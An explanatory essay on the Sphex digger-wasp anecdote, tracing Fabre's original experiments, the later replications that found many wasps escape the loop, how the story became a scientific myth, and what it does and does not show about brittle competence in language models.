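# The Sphex wasp and brittle competence in insects and language models

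## What is the story of the Sphex wasp?

*Sphex* is a genus of digger wasps with more than 130 species. The wasps are solitary, meaning that each female builds and stocks her nest alone, though many females may dig close together. She fills the nest with insects she has paralysed with her sting, and her larvae eat them alive. Biologists call this stocking "provisioning".

Outside entomology, people mostly know the wasp from an anecdote. While she is inspecting her burrow, an experimenter moves her prey a few inches from the entrance. She brings it back and inspects the burrow again, and she repeats this each time he moves the prey, until he gives up. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have retold the anecdote since the 1970s as proof that behaviour can look intelligent but be mindless. Critics of language models, the computer systems behind chatbots, raise a similar suspicion when a model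 solves a hard problem and then fails on a slightly altered version.

### The nesting routine

Jean-Henri Fabre (1823–1915) was a French naturalist and science writer who spent more than forty years of retirement studying insects. *The Hunting Wasps* (Fabre, 1916) is an English translation of his essays, most of which first appeared in French in 1879. It describes the yellow-winged Sphex, *Sphex flavipennis*, which hunts crickets.

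The female works in September, on sandy ground in full sun, usually in a band of ten or twenty or more. She digs a tunnel with her forefeet within a few hours. It runs level for two or three inches, bends sharply, and slopes down for another two or three inches to an oval cell. Then she flies off to hunt.

To watch the attack up close, Fabre waited until a wasp had left her cricket at the entrance, then swapped it for an unstung one. The wasp chased the new cricket and threw it on its back. She lay belly to belly with it, facing the other way, gripped the tip of its abdomen by a filament with her jaws, pinned its hind legs with her forelegs and pushed its head back until the neck joint opened. She stung it in the neck, then in the joint between the first two segments of the thorax, and lastly towards the abdomen. A cricket has three widely spaced nerve centres that control its three pairs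 of legs, and Fabre thought the three stings were aimed at these, although on other occasions he could make out only two stings. The sting paralyses the cricket without killing it. Fabre kept stung crickets fresh in glass tubes for a month and a half, and a larva eats its whole supply in less than two weeks.

The wasp carries the cricket, which weighs several times as much as she does, back to her burrow by one antenna. She flies where she can and walks the last stretch with the cricket slung between her legs. At the burrow she sets it down so that its antennae just touch the entrance, then runs down alone. A few seconds later her head reappears, and she takes hold of the antennae and pulls the cricket in.

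The wasp puts three or four crickets in each cell, stacked on their backs with their heads at the far end. She lays an egg on one of them, across the breast and close to the sting wounds, where the cricket does not react to the larva's first bites. She walls up the cell and usually digs and stocks two more beside it. Finally, she sweeps the sand she dug out back down the passage and strengthens the plug with gravel and bits of dead leaf, leaving no visible trace of the nest.

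Fabre estimated that each female lays about thirty eggs, which requires about ten burrows in a month. Each egg needs three or four crickets, so roughly a hundred times a season the wasp must set down a cricket, inspect the burrow and drag the cricket in. The famous experiment interferes with this sequence only during the few seconds when the wasp is underground and the cricket is outside.

### The story as Wooldridge told it

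Fabre devised the experiment, but cognitive scientists learned of it from Dean Wooldridge, an American engineer who became a science writer. His book on brain research for general readers, *The Machinery of the Brain* (Wooldridge, 1963), includes a chapter on the "wired-in" behaviour of lower animals. The philosopher Fred Keijzer later traced the anecdote's history in *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013), which reprints Wooldridge's version in full.

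Wooldridge first describes how the wasp digs, hunts, stings, and stores her cricket in what he compares to a deep-freeze. To a human observer, he writes, this routine has "a convincing flavor of logic and thoughtfulness". But if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside inspecting her burrow, she comes out, drags it back to the threshold but no further, and goes in to inspect again. She does this each time the cricket is moved. "The wasp never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in", Wooldridge writes, and he reports that the procedure was once repeated forty times, always with the same result.

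Wooldridge thought a computer scientist would recognise the wasp's behaviour as a set of subroutines triggered by the input. A subroutine is a stored block of instructions that a program runs whenever a certain condition comes up. In this comparison, roughly, arriving at the entrance with a cricket triggers one block, which makes the wasp put it down and go inside, and coming out to find the cricket at the entrance triggers another, which makes her pull it in. An experimenter who moves the cricket prevents the second condition from occurring, and when the wasp brings the cricket back, she meets the first condition again. Nothing in this arrangement records that she has already inspected the burrow, so nothing within it can end the loop. Keijzer points out that Wooldridge used the likeness between insect and computer as a starting point for a mechanical account of the human brain.

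Wooldridge's retelling simplified Fabre's account. Fabre's three or four crickets and one egg became one cricket and several eggs, which is a minor change. More importantly, Wooldridge wrote of "the wasp Sphex" as though every member of the genus behaved this way, and he left out Fabre's name, so readers could not easily check the report. Keijzer found a probable source, *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, in the reading list of Wooldridge's book. *The Science of Life* names Fabre and, in the same paragraph, mentions a later trial with a different outcome. The experiment has given mixed results ever since Fabre's day.

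Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter then brought the story to a wider audience. Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, quoted Wooldridge's passage in 1973 and kept writing about the wasp for thirty years. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, quoted a nearly identical version from a later Wooldridge book in his *Scientific American* column in 1982. Keijzer searched the web in August 2009 for "Sphex" together with either man's name and found 967 pages.

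### What "sphexish" means

World Wide Words' *Sphexish* explains that *Sphex* is the classical Greek word for a wasp. Hofstadter coined the English adjective "sphexish" to describe behaviour that looks thoughtful but is a fixed routine. The routine becomes apparent when the behaviour continues after it no longer serves a purpose.

Hofstadter, in the passage reproduced as *Sphex*, allows that the experimenter may have been the one in a rut, since he too did the same thing forty times. Joking aside, he found the anecdote shocking. Here was something "supremely unconscious" underneath what had looked like reflection, and the opposite of how people see themselves. He named the quality sphexishness and its opposite antisphexishness, and proposed that consciousness is nothing more than antisphexishness in the highest possible degree. That is a great deal to rest on one wasp. What Hofstadter and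 Dennett built on the story is a large subject of its own, but the word already commits anyone who uses it to four separate claims:

- The behaviour looks purposeful.
- It persists when its point is gone.
- Repetition teaches the animal nothing.
- The animal does not notice that it is repeating itself.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone who watches the undisturbed routine can confirm that it looks purposeful. An observer can measure persistence by counting visits, but must also know what the visits are for to call the later ones pointless. To detect learning, an observer can compare early trials with late ones, or one day with the next. Noticing is much harder to establish because it happens inside the animal, and counting visits to a burrow does not reveal it directly.

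People can repeat an action needlessly and still notice that they are doing it or have just done it. Merow (2013), in *Wasps on Autopilot*, recalls washing her hands at work with her mind on a difficult problem and taking a second, needless squirt of soap. Her hand had carried out a well-practised movement, yet she noticed at once. Somebody who goes back three times to check that the stove is off may be fully aware of repeating herself and do it anyway. A wasp that inspects her burrow forty times has certainly persisted, and has failed to learn within that run of trials. Hofstadter's remarks about consciousness depend on the further inference that she noticed nothing.

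### Language models and small changes

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers a computer sets during training. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing to predict text, then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The term now also covers systems that process computer code, images and commands to other software, as in the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

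A language model's writing often looks like the product of thought, much as the wasp's housekeeping does. The sceptical explanation is that the model has stored a vast number of patterns and returns whichever one fits. *Representation in large language models* (2025) examines an extreme form of this idea, the look-up table, which lists each input beside its matching output. The paper rejects this as a general account of how language models work, but illustrates how such a system would be limited with the example of a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and so has no answer to 13 × 12.

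A child who has memorized the multiplication table can answer any question in it as well as a child who knows how to multiply, so we can't use those questions to tell the two apart. A question outside the table, such as 13 × 12, might reveal the difference. Such a question is a perturbation, a small, deliberate change to a task made to see whether behaviour changes as it should. Moving the cricket is also a perturbation. The wasp's usual sequence of actions suits the usual situation, so the experimenter changes one detail to find out whether she can do anything else.

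Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, what someone does on a given occasion, from competence, what she is able to do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The two can differ in either direction. The child with the memorised table performs perfectly up to 12 × 12 but cannot multiply. Another child, who can multiply, may get 13 × 12 wrong because she is nervous or because her teacher does not allow pen and paper, so one wrong answer does not show that a child cannot multiply.

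Researchers have had this argument about language models too, in a dispute that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Webb and colleagues found that models could equal or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with the alphabet in a scrambled order. The models scored lower, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting along the new alphabet, which language models did badly unless they could run a computer program. If that is right, the scores fell because the models counted badly, and the drop doesn't show whether they can reason by analogy.

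The wasp story relies on the same inference from performance to competence. A wasp that goes back into her burrow forty times performs badly by the standard of an observer who wants the cricket underground. Wooldridge and Hofstadter concluded that she could only follow the routine. They may have been right, but forty failures under one artificial condition cannot establish this unless we also know something about what other wasps do, what the same wasp does on another day, and what the inspection achieves.

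Two questions remain. The first is whether the story is true of the wasp. The second is whether it fits language models, so that a model that fails after a small change is running a routine that no longer serves its purpose. Some language model could be a good example of sphexishness even if the wasp is a poor one.

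## What happened when the experiment was repeated?

Keijzer calls Fabre's experiment with the moved cricket the "cricket test". Between 1879 and 1985, at least six observers or pairs of observers published results from it, on eight species of digger wasp. In five of those species, including the yellow-winged Sphex that the story is based on, some wasps stopped making the extra visit and took the prey straight in.

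### Fabre's colonies

Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times and gave up before she did, though his "forty times over" may be a round figure. Every other wasp he tried in that colony behaved the same way, but he does not say how many he tried or how long he kept at each. The following year he tested a new generation at the same site and got the same result.

Fabre then tested another colony some distance away. The first wasp repeated the usual routine two or three times, then got astride the cricket, took its antennae in her jaws and dragged it directly into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others, and Fabre cheerfully admitted that he was now the fool. The next day he tried again in a different place, and the wasp repeated the routine every time.

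Fabre put the difference down to ancestry. Young wasps nest where their parents nested, so he thought of each colony as a tribe that handed down its sharp or dull wits. He did not try to separate ancestry from other things that varied between the sites, such as the soil, the slope or the local parasites, and he had no way to do so. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with his rejection of evolution and his belief that instincts had never varied to any real extent, because it implies that neighbouring stocks of one species inherit different behaviour.

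Fabre then tested the white-edged Sphex, *Sphex albisecta*, which hunts locusts and digs a vertical shaft. She too went down alone each time he pushed her locust back from the edge. He gives no count, and says he cannot tell whether this species also varies from district to district. When he finally took the locust away, the wasp searched for a long time, went down into the burrow, came up and carefully sealed it with nothing inside. A related species, the Languedocian Sphex, did much the same when he emptied her stocked cell. She went in, stayed a while, came out and walled up the entrance.

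These results help explain why Fabre described the flexible wasps as a minority of "revolutionaries" and the stubborn ones as the crowd. Keijzer remarks that Fabre gives no reason for this description, and that it suited his belief in blind instinct. Both points are fair, but of the three yellow-winged colonies Fabre had tested, two were stubborn and only one was flexible, though three colonies are too few to show what is normal for a species.

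In *The Tachytes*, a later essay on another genus of digger wasps, Fabre describes repeating the experiment on Panzer's Tachytes, which also hunts locusts and leaves her prey at the burrow entrance. However often he moved the prey, she went down alone. Again he gives no count, and the species was so rare that he met it only occasionally. Not every species in the genus leaves its prey outside. A close relative that hunts mantises flies in and enters at once with her prey trailing behind her, so an experimenter has no chance to move it.

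### The Peckhams' wasp

George and Elizabeth Peckham were American entomologists who took up solitary wasps after reading Fabre. They admired him, as Darwin had, but disagreed with him on most important points. Fabre argued that a wasp's instincts must be perfect and unchanging, because any departure from them would wipe out the species. The Peckhams were Darwinians, and natural selection needs variation. In 1898 they reported variation in everything they examined: the shape of the nest, how the wasp dug it, whether she closed it when she left, and how she stung her prey.

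They tried the cricket test on a single wasp, a great golden digger (*Sphex ichneumoneus*), which is an American species that hunts grasshoppers. They published the results in a two-page paper in 1900 and again at the end of a popular book in 1905, and Keijzer reprints their account. On the first day that they moved her grasshopper, they shifted it five or six inches back each time she went below. Four times she brought it to the same spot and went down again. The fifth time, she seized it by the head and backed into the nest with it without pausing. The next day she carried it in after they had moved it four times, going in head first. On the last day she put it down and ran inside seven times before dragging it in.

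One such wasp is enough to refute the claim that no digger wasp can leave the loop, but not to show how common the ability is. She also belonged to a different species from the wasps Fabre studied in France, so she did not contradict what he saw there. The flexible colony that Fabre himself observed is a better counterexample.

The wasp's three scores, four, four and seven, also bear on learning. Repetition had some effect on her, because she changed what she did within each session. But she did not get quicker from one day to the next, and we would expect her to if she had worked out on the first day that inspecting again was pointless. A temporary weakening of the urge to inspect would produce the same pattern. Three sessions with one animal are too few to settle the question, though the scores fit poorly with the idea that her routine can't change, and also with the idea that she understood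 the trick.

### Wasps that hunt caterpillars

In the 1930s biologists in a new field, ethology, began to study wild animals with planned experiments, systematic notes and marks on individual animals. Gerard Baerends, a student of Niko Tinbergen, and his future wife studied *Ammophila adriaansei* (then *A. campestris*), a small digger wasp that stocks its nests with caterpillars. His 1941 report includes the cricket test, with a caterpillar in place of the cricket.

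Baerends described the behaviour as a chain in which each link sets up the conditions for the next. As Keijzer summarises it, the wasp leaves the caterpillar beside the burrow, digs a little and goes in head first. She then backs out, turns round and stands with her abdomen over the hole, facing the place where she left the caterpillar. Normally she then grabs it and drags it in backwards. If the caterpillar had been moved, she fetched it and started the chain again, and Baerends could make her do this up to twenty times. Eventually, though, she skipped the digging and the trip inside, let go of the caterpillar only long enough to turn round, and pulled it in.

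To explain both the long repetition and the eventual escape, Baerends proposed that a wasp has a hierarchy of internal states, which he called *Stimmungen*, or moods. Each mood makes some actions available and shuts out the rest. Pulling in a caterpillar is a low-level mood with few actions, so the wasp can switch to something else but has few options. On this account, the cricket test takes place when her behaviour is unusually limited. The same study produced Baerends' better-known discovery, that a wasp can look after several nests at once and remember the state of each.

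Walter Teschner studied the question again in 1959 using Baerends' methods and confirmed the maximum of twenty repetitions for *A. adriaansei*. In a related species, *Ammophila sabulosa*, the wasps gave up the extra visit after three or four repetitions at most. This limit was the same whether the wasps turned round above ground or inside the burrow, although those that turned inside needed the visit to face the right way. Two species in one genus, tested in the same way by the same observer, differed by a factor of five or more, so anyone who describes how "the digger wasp" behaves is averaging over large differences between species.

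Teschner also ran a single trial with *Podalonia affinis*, another caterpillar hunter. The wasp repeated the visit fifteen times, then came up so fast that she grabbed the caterpillar before he could move it. The result is hard to score because she got the caterpillar without giving up her routine.

On sandy slopes, a caterpillar often slides away while the wasp is busy at the hole, which repeats the cricket test without an experimenter. Teschner's most striking case happened this way. A wasp he had marked as number 91 hauled her caterpillar up a steep slope to her nest six times, and each time it slipped before she could turn and catch it. The seventh time, she held it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it up until it lay above the opening, braked it with her legs as she turned, and then seized it and drew it in. Teschner concluded that at least some individuals can come up with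 a new way past an obstacle. A single success could be luck, but she changed her grip, the caterpillar's position and her leg movements all in one attempt, which looks like more than dropping one step from a sequence.

Baerends and Teschner agreed on the figures for the species they both tested. Neither thought the wasps' behaviour was wholly fixed or wholly flexible, but Baerends suspected that much of the apparent variability was only a response to local circumstances, while Teschner stressed how much the animals varied. Keijzer suggests that Baerends' emphasis came from his theory of innate behaviour, which is plausible but hard to check.

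Later reports were mostly brief. In 1971 A. L. Steiner put another digger wasp, *Liris nigra*, into unusual situations, but did not try the cricket test. Steiner concluded that earlier writers had overestimated how fixed the wasp's behaviour was. W. A. Ribi and L. Ribi tried the test on the Australian *Sphex cognatus* in 1979. They wrote that the wasp repeated the visit "several times" and then went directly into the hole with her prey.

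### Brockmann's 31 wasps

Jane Brockmann ran the only experiment large enough to calculate a proportion from, as part of a five-year study of the great golden digger, the species the Peckhams had used. She published it in 1985, and Keijzer describes the procedure. Brockmann marked sixteen positions around the nest entrance, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres in each of four directions at right angles. One of these was where the wasp had left the prey. Each time the wasp was inside the nest, Brockmann moved the prey to another of the remaining fifteen positions, in random order, until she had used them all or the wasp ended the trial. Finally, she put the prey back where the wasp had originally left it.

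Twelve of the 31 wasps completed the procedure, repeating the visit fifteen times. Ten stopped repeating the visit and drew the prey in from a spot it had been moved to. Five gave up searching for the missing prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

The share of wasps that broke out depends on which ones count.

| Wasps included | Number | Broke out | Repeated to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
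| All those tested | 31 | 10 (32%) | 12 (39%) |
| Without the four that did not finish | 27 | 10 (37%) | 12 (44%) |
| Only those that broke out or went the full course | 22 | 10 (45%) | 12 (55%) |

A measure of how often the trick traps a wasp might also count the five that gave up as escapes, since they too stopped repeating themselves. That makes 15 of 31, or 48%. But giving up is a poor sort of escape, because the wasp loses prey she has already caught and carried home. By any count, the wasps that dragged the prey in were neither a large majority nor a rare exception.

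When Brockmann finally returned the prey to its original place, the wasp always drew it in. So the 12 persistent wasps had not lost interest and could still finish the job. They acted as though following a rule to pull the prey in if it was in the right spot and otherwise to fetch it and start again. That is very close to the program Wooldridge described, so his account may fit these 12 wasps well, but it fails as an account of the genus.

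The ten escapes also have more than one possible explanation. A wasp might have pulled the prey in from a new position because fourteen fruitless visits had weakened her habit, or because that position was close enough to the usual one to trigger the usual response. Random ordering makes it possible to tell these explanations apart, given the trial and position at which each wasp broke out, which the totals alone don't show.

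Brockmann then retested 14 wasps. Four stayed in the loop and five broke out, but Keijzer does not give the outcome for the other five. The break-out share is 5 of 14 (36%), or 5 of 9 (56%) if only the known outcomes count. Keijzer also does not report whether the same wasps escaped both times, which would help show whether escaping is a lasting trait of some individuals, as Fabre implied when he spoke of clever tribes, or chance on the day.

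The whole record looks like this:

| Observer and date | Wasp | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged Sphex (*S. flavipennis*), first colony, two seasons | All kept repeating, one of them forty times |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, colony in another district | Took the prey in after two or three trials, some sooner, some later |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, third locality | Kept repeating; no count |
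| Fabre, 1879 | White-edged Sphex (*S. albisecta*) | Kept repeating; no count |
| Fabre, later essay | Panzer's Tachytes | Kept repeating; no count |
| Peckhams, 1900 | Great golden digger (*S. ichneumoneus*), one wasp | Took the prey in on all three days, after about four, four and seven displacements |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repetitions, then took the prey in |
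| Teschner, 1959 | *A. adriaansei* | Up to twenty repetitions, then took the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *A. sabulosa* | Three or four repetitions at most, then took the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalonia affinis*, one wasp | Fifteen repetitions, then seized the prey before he could move it |
| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *S. cognatus* | Several repetitions, then took the prey in |
| Brockmann, 1985 | Great golden digger, 31 wasps | 12 repeated throughout, 10 took the prey in, 5 gave up, 4 did not finish |
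| Brockmann, 1985, retest | Great golden digger, 14 wasps | 4 repeated throughout, 5 took the prey in, 5 not accounted for |

Repetition was seen in every species tested, so Fabre neither imagined it nor happened to pick an abnormal wasp. But apart from the odd case of *Podalonia*, the only wasps on record that kept repeating until the test ended were those tested by Fabre and Brockmann, who each decided when to stop.

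### Why forty repetitions do not make an endless loop

When the experimenter stops a run, the count gives only the minimum number of rounds the wasp would have completed. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The wasp went on for at least forty rounds, and nobody knows how many more it would have done. Some of the *Ammophila* wasps that Baerends and Teschner tested went on for as many as twenty rounds and then escaped. If Baerends and Teschner had stopped at fifteen, as Brockmann did, they would have recorded those wasps as stuck.

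If a wasp has the same small chance, *p*, of pulling her prey straight in on every trial, the chance that she is still repeating after *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 4%, about 54% of wasps will still be repeating after 15 trials, 20% after 40, and fewer than 2% after 100. Among the 22 wasps in Brockmann's study that either stopped repeating or completed the full course of trials, 55% were still repeating after 15. Her result is what one would expect if every one of those wasps would eventually have stopped.

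The result would also fit if about half the wasps could never escape and the others did so within a few trials. Longer runs would distinguish the two possibilities, and so would the timing of the ten escapes. The escapes would be scattered across the fifteen trials if all the wasps had the same small chance of escaping on each one, but would cluster near the start if some wasps escaped quickly and the rest never could.

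The same formula limits what we can conclude from Fabre's famous wasp. If her chance of breaking out had been 7% on each trial, she would still have had roughly one chance in twenty of lasting forty rounds. Her run therefore suggests that her chance was not much higher than 7%, but it could have been any lower figure, including zero. Fabre also tried a number of wasps and reported a count for only one, perhaps because hers was the longest run. A real wasp's chance of escaping need not stay constant, and it may well rise with repeated visits.

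These results don't show that the wasp is intelligent. Fifteen fruitless inspections in a row is a lot, and many digger wasps do persist long after an observer would have changed tactics. But the evidence doesn't support Wooldridge's stronger claim that the wasp never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in.

### How the exceptions disappeared

Fabre himself began to leave the mixed results out of the story. In his essay on the Tachytes, he compares this wasp to the yellow-winged Sphex he had so often teased, and calls her a narrow conservative, "learning nothing and forgetting nothing". The comparison leaves out the Sphex colony that had outwitted him.

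Other naturalists then retold the forty repetitions without mentioning the flexible colony. Keijzer lists George Romanes (1886), the Peckhams (1898) and Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1900). The Peckhams' omission is surprising, because they could have used Fabre's own wasps as evidence against him. J. A. Bierens de Haan (1940) was one of the few who did mention the colony. For a time the Peckhams' result made up for the omission. Lloyd Morgan reported it as soon as it appeared, and psychology books of the late 1920s cited Fabre and the Peckhams as the two sides of an open dispute about whether instinct is fixed.

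In 1931 *The Science of Life*, Wooldridge's probable source, still included both results. It told Fabre's story and compared the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels, each arranged to set the next one going. The same paragraph then described the Peckhams' American Sphex as "not quite so automatic", because after her prey had been moved several times she dragged it straight in.

Wooldridge's 1963 version follows theirs closely. In both, the wasp goes inside to see that all is well and never thinks of pulling the cricket "straight in", and both end with forty repetitions, "always with the same result". This shared wording is much stronger evidence than the reading list alone that he took the story from them. Wooldridge replaced the cog-wheels with subroutines and left out the Peckhams. We can only guess why he left the Peckhams out. Keijzer supposes that he was so struck by the likeness to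 a computer program that he ignored the rest.

The omission mattered more because Wooldridge wrote for people interested in control systems, circuits and brains, who knew little about wasps and had no reason to look them up. A naturalist in 1963 might have remembered the old dispute.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists took the passage from Wooldridge, or from Dennett and Hofstadter, who had taken it from him, and some broadened the claim. Keijzer quotes Kim Sterelny (1990) crediting Sphex with "a single, invariable behaviour pattern", Achim Stephan (1999) stating that the wasps do not learn, and Matthew Elton (2003) asserting that an experimenter can catch out *all* Sphex wasps. By 1990, the results of the Peckhams, Baerends and Teschner had been in print for more than thirty years, Ribi and Ribi's for eleven, and Brockmann's for five, though some were in German or in specialist journals.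 Dennett eventually corrected the story.

Some people who used the wasp as an example knew it had been questioned. In 2007 Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used it to illustrate the difference between cognitive and non-cognitive information, but admitted in a footnote that recent work had questioned whether the wasp's behaviour was rigid at all. They wrote that the general idea was clear enough even if the example failed. That is a reasonable defence of an illustration, since a made-up wasp could serve just as well, but it doesn't justify the many writers who cited the wasp as evidence about insects.

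*Acquiesced and unrefuted* (Letrud, 2020), a thesis on scientific myths, uses "the Inflexible Sphex" as one of four examples. Letrud defines a scientific myth as a factual statement that reviewed academic publications repeat far more widely and for far longer than the evidence warrants. His searches found 404 citations of Wooldridge's two books, but only 66 were in works that mention a wasp. A search for "sphexish" and related forms produced 72 results, including about 20 peer-reviewed articles that repeated the story. Letrud suspects the total number of such articles is well under a hundred. He had collected 524 peer-reviewed articles that repeat the "learning pyramid", a baseless chart of how much people remember from reading, listening and doing. The Sphex myth is small by comparison, and its influence came from a few widely read authors.

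Letrud takes the facts about the wasps from Keijzer, so he does not confirm them independently. His short summary is also slanted against the story. It contrasts the story with many studies that report flexible behaviour but omits the 12 wasps that stayed in Brockmann's loop to the end. Learning only that the story is a myth would mislead a reader about as much as learning only Wooldridge's version.

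Teaching and reference pages now include part of the correction. NC State University's *Case Study*, an undated page for students, presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour. It explains the loop as a fixed action pattern, a stereotyped sequence of movements triggered by a particular stimulus. The page attributes the experiment to the Languedocian Sphex, the species whose cell Fabre emptied, and ends its quotation where Fabre loses patience, just before he describes the colony that escaped the loop. But it adds that not every species is so inflexible. In a closely related one, some wasps behave like Fabre's, some abandon the nest and some drag the prey straight in, which are the three main outcomes Brockmann recorded. Students can learn from the page that wasps vary, but not that Fabre saw the variation within a single species.

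The Encyclopedia of Life, a public reference site, is less accurate. Its entry on the great golden digger says that Wooldridge, whose name it misspells, observed this species repeating itself continually, and gives the behaviour as an example of genetic determinism. Wooldridge observed no wasps, and the forty repetitions come from the yellow-winged Sphex. The Peckhams' wasp, a great golden digger, broke out of the loop on every day of the trial, and ten of Brockmann's, of the same species, did the same. The entry even cites Brockmann in support of calling the loop a fixed action pattern. Two pages can't show how teachers generally tell the story, but they are the sort a student would find first.

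### Why people kept telling it

Keijzer offers two explanations for the story's long life, and regards them as compatible.

One explanation for why the anecdote flourished is that it suits opposite philosophies. Fabre thought the human mind was separate from instinct, and a wasp that seems clever but turns out to be acting blindly supports that division. Wooldridge and Dennett thought minds are mechanisms, and for them the same wasp shows how a mechanism can produce what looks like thought, which implies that human thought may be a grander case of the same thing. If both camps can use an anecdote, neither has much reason to check it. These writers did put the story to opposite uses, which supports this explanation, but it does not explain why this anecdote flourished when many other tales of insect instinct would have served, including Fabre's own account of a wasp sealing her empty burrow.

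Keijzer's other explanation is psychological. People sort what they see into agents and mere objects quickly and without deliberation, and even simple moving shapes can seem strongly alive. In a study he cites, Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson (2003) found that displays which usually gave this impression stopped doing so when viewers controlled them. Similarly, the Sphex wasp seems to be an agent until the experimenter can make her repeat herself at will, and then she abruptly seems to be a machine.

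This would explain why Hofstadter felt a jolt that the dry figures from Brockmann's study do not produce. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments used moving displays rather than written anecdotes, and Keijzer himself says the idea still needs testing. The idea would be easy to test by giving one group of readers Wooldridge's passage and another group a version in which the wasp repeats herself just as often without anyone making her do it, then asking both groups to rate how much of a mind she has. If the experimenter's control makes the difference, the group that read Wooldridge's passage should give her a lower rating.

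Another explanation is that authors simply copied Wooldridge's short, vivid passage, which they could quote whole without knowing anything about insects. Keijzer's history supplies most of the evidence for this. Letrud blames the spread of scientific myths mainly on poor scholarly habits of this kind, and he and the librarian Sigbjørn Hernes found that corrections tend to get lost among the many publications that still affirm the error. This is the best documented of the three explanations, because anyone can trace the repeated quotations from Wooldridge in print. It explains how the story spread from book to book, but not why so many people liked it enough to copy it.

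## Why does the wasp go back into the burrow?

Whether the wasp's repeated visits are pointless depends on what they are for. Wooldridge and Hofstadter thought they were pointless because the wasp had already looked inside. Biologists who have watched digger wasps closely suggest several uses for a visit, and some of these would make a second or third visit sensible, though none easily accounts for forty.

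### What the visit may be for

A wasp that drags her prey in backwards must first turn so that her abdomen points down the hole. Some wasps go in head first, turn round underground, and come up head first beside the prey. Teschner pointed out that these wasps could skip the visit only by learning to turn at the entrance. Keijzer reports Teschner's complaint that older accounts, including Fabre's, do not make clear whether the wasp turned inside. But Fabre describes his yellow-winged Sphex coming back up head first, so she had probably turned round below.

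Turning can't be the whole explanation, because Teschner's *Ammophila sabulosa* repeated the visit just as often when they turned above ground, and the Peckhams' wasp once went in head first without turning at all.

Brockmann favoured a different explanation. Prey can easily lodge in the tunnel when the wasp pulls it in backwards, and she thought the repeated repositioning and re-entry was "almost certainly" an adaptation to this. That would explain why a wasp insists on returning the prey to one exact spot, and why the most persistent wasps drew it in as soon as Brockmann put it back there. Why the wasp must also go underground is less clear, unless she is checking that the way is clear. Brockmann also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when the wasp comes up, so wasps face this problem even without an experimenter. Keijzer gives only Brockmann's judgement on how often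 prey jams.

Something may also have got into the burrow. Brockmann's *Tool Use in Digger Wasps* describes how a Sphex leaving to hunt scrapes a little soil across the side tunnel to the brood chamber but leaves the main tunnel open. *Ammophila*, by contrast, covers her entrance with a pebble or a bit of debris that fits it precisely. Because the Sphex's main tunnel stays open for the whole hunt, she has a good reason to look inside once when she returns.

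Parasites are a serious danger to these nests. Rosenheim (2021), in *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment*, observed *Ammophila dysmica* in California's Sierra Nevada over six summers. The species' main enemy there is a small parasitic wasp, *Argochrysis armilla*, which finds nests while the owner is digging, learns where they are and watches them for hours or days. When the owner opens the nest to bring in a caterpillar, the parasite slips in and lays its eggs, often while the owner is still inside. A parasitic fly also drops live larvae down the shaft from the rim.

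A wasp that visits her nest can throw out fly larvae while cleaning it, but cleaning has shown no effect against *Argochrysis*, which glues its eggs to the caterpillar or the cell (Rosenheim and Sandri, 2025). *Argochrysis* gets in almost only while the nest is open, so repeated visits may also give it more time to enter.

Other females of the same species are a further threat. Field, Accleton and Foster (2018), in *Crozier's Effect and the Acceptance of Intraspecific Brood Parasites*, studied *Ammophila pubescens* on English heaths and found that rivals had interfered with 11.5% of nests. The intruder throws out the owner's egg and the caterpillar it is stuck to, then usually returns with a caterpillar and an egg of her own. Most females both do this to others and have it done to them. But the swap happens during the two or three days when the owner is away, so it gives her a reason to check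 the nest after a long absence, but not to check again after a few seconds.

### When is another look worth it?

A visit is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that something is wrong in the burrow, *L* is what the wasp loses if she misses it, and *c* is the cost of going in. We can measure *L* and *c* as fractions of the effort needed to raise one offspring. Field and colleagues estimated that, for *A. pubescens*, digging makes up 53% of that effort, catching prey 31% and laying eggs 16%. Allowing for failures, one offspring takes an average of 1.2 burrows and 4.2 caterpillars, so a wasp that loses one burrow and one caterpillar loses about half an offspring's worth of work.

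Let *L* be 0.5, and suppose the wasp loses 0.005 by making a visit. Going in is worthwhile whenever the chance of trouble is above 1%. The loss per visit and all the chances in this table are invented for illustration.

| Visit | Chance of trouble | Expected loss avoided | Cost of visit | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On returning from a hunt | 2% | 0.010 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Seconds later, with no new sign of danger | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | No |
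| Seconds later, if moved prey is a sign of danger | 3% | 0.015 | 0.005 | Yes |

The last row is there because a paralysed cricket does not walk off. If it has moved, an ant or another wasp may have moved it, and the same animal may have been in the burrow. Nobody seems to have measured whether burrows are more likely to have a problem when the prey has been moved. Even if they are, a moved cricket should be weaker evidence of a problem each time the wasp goes down and finds nothing wrong.

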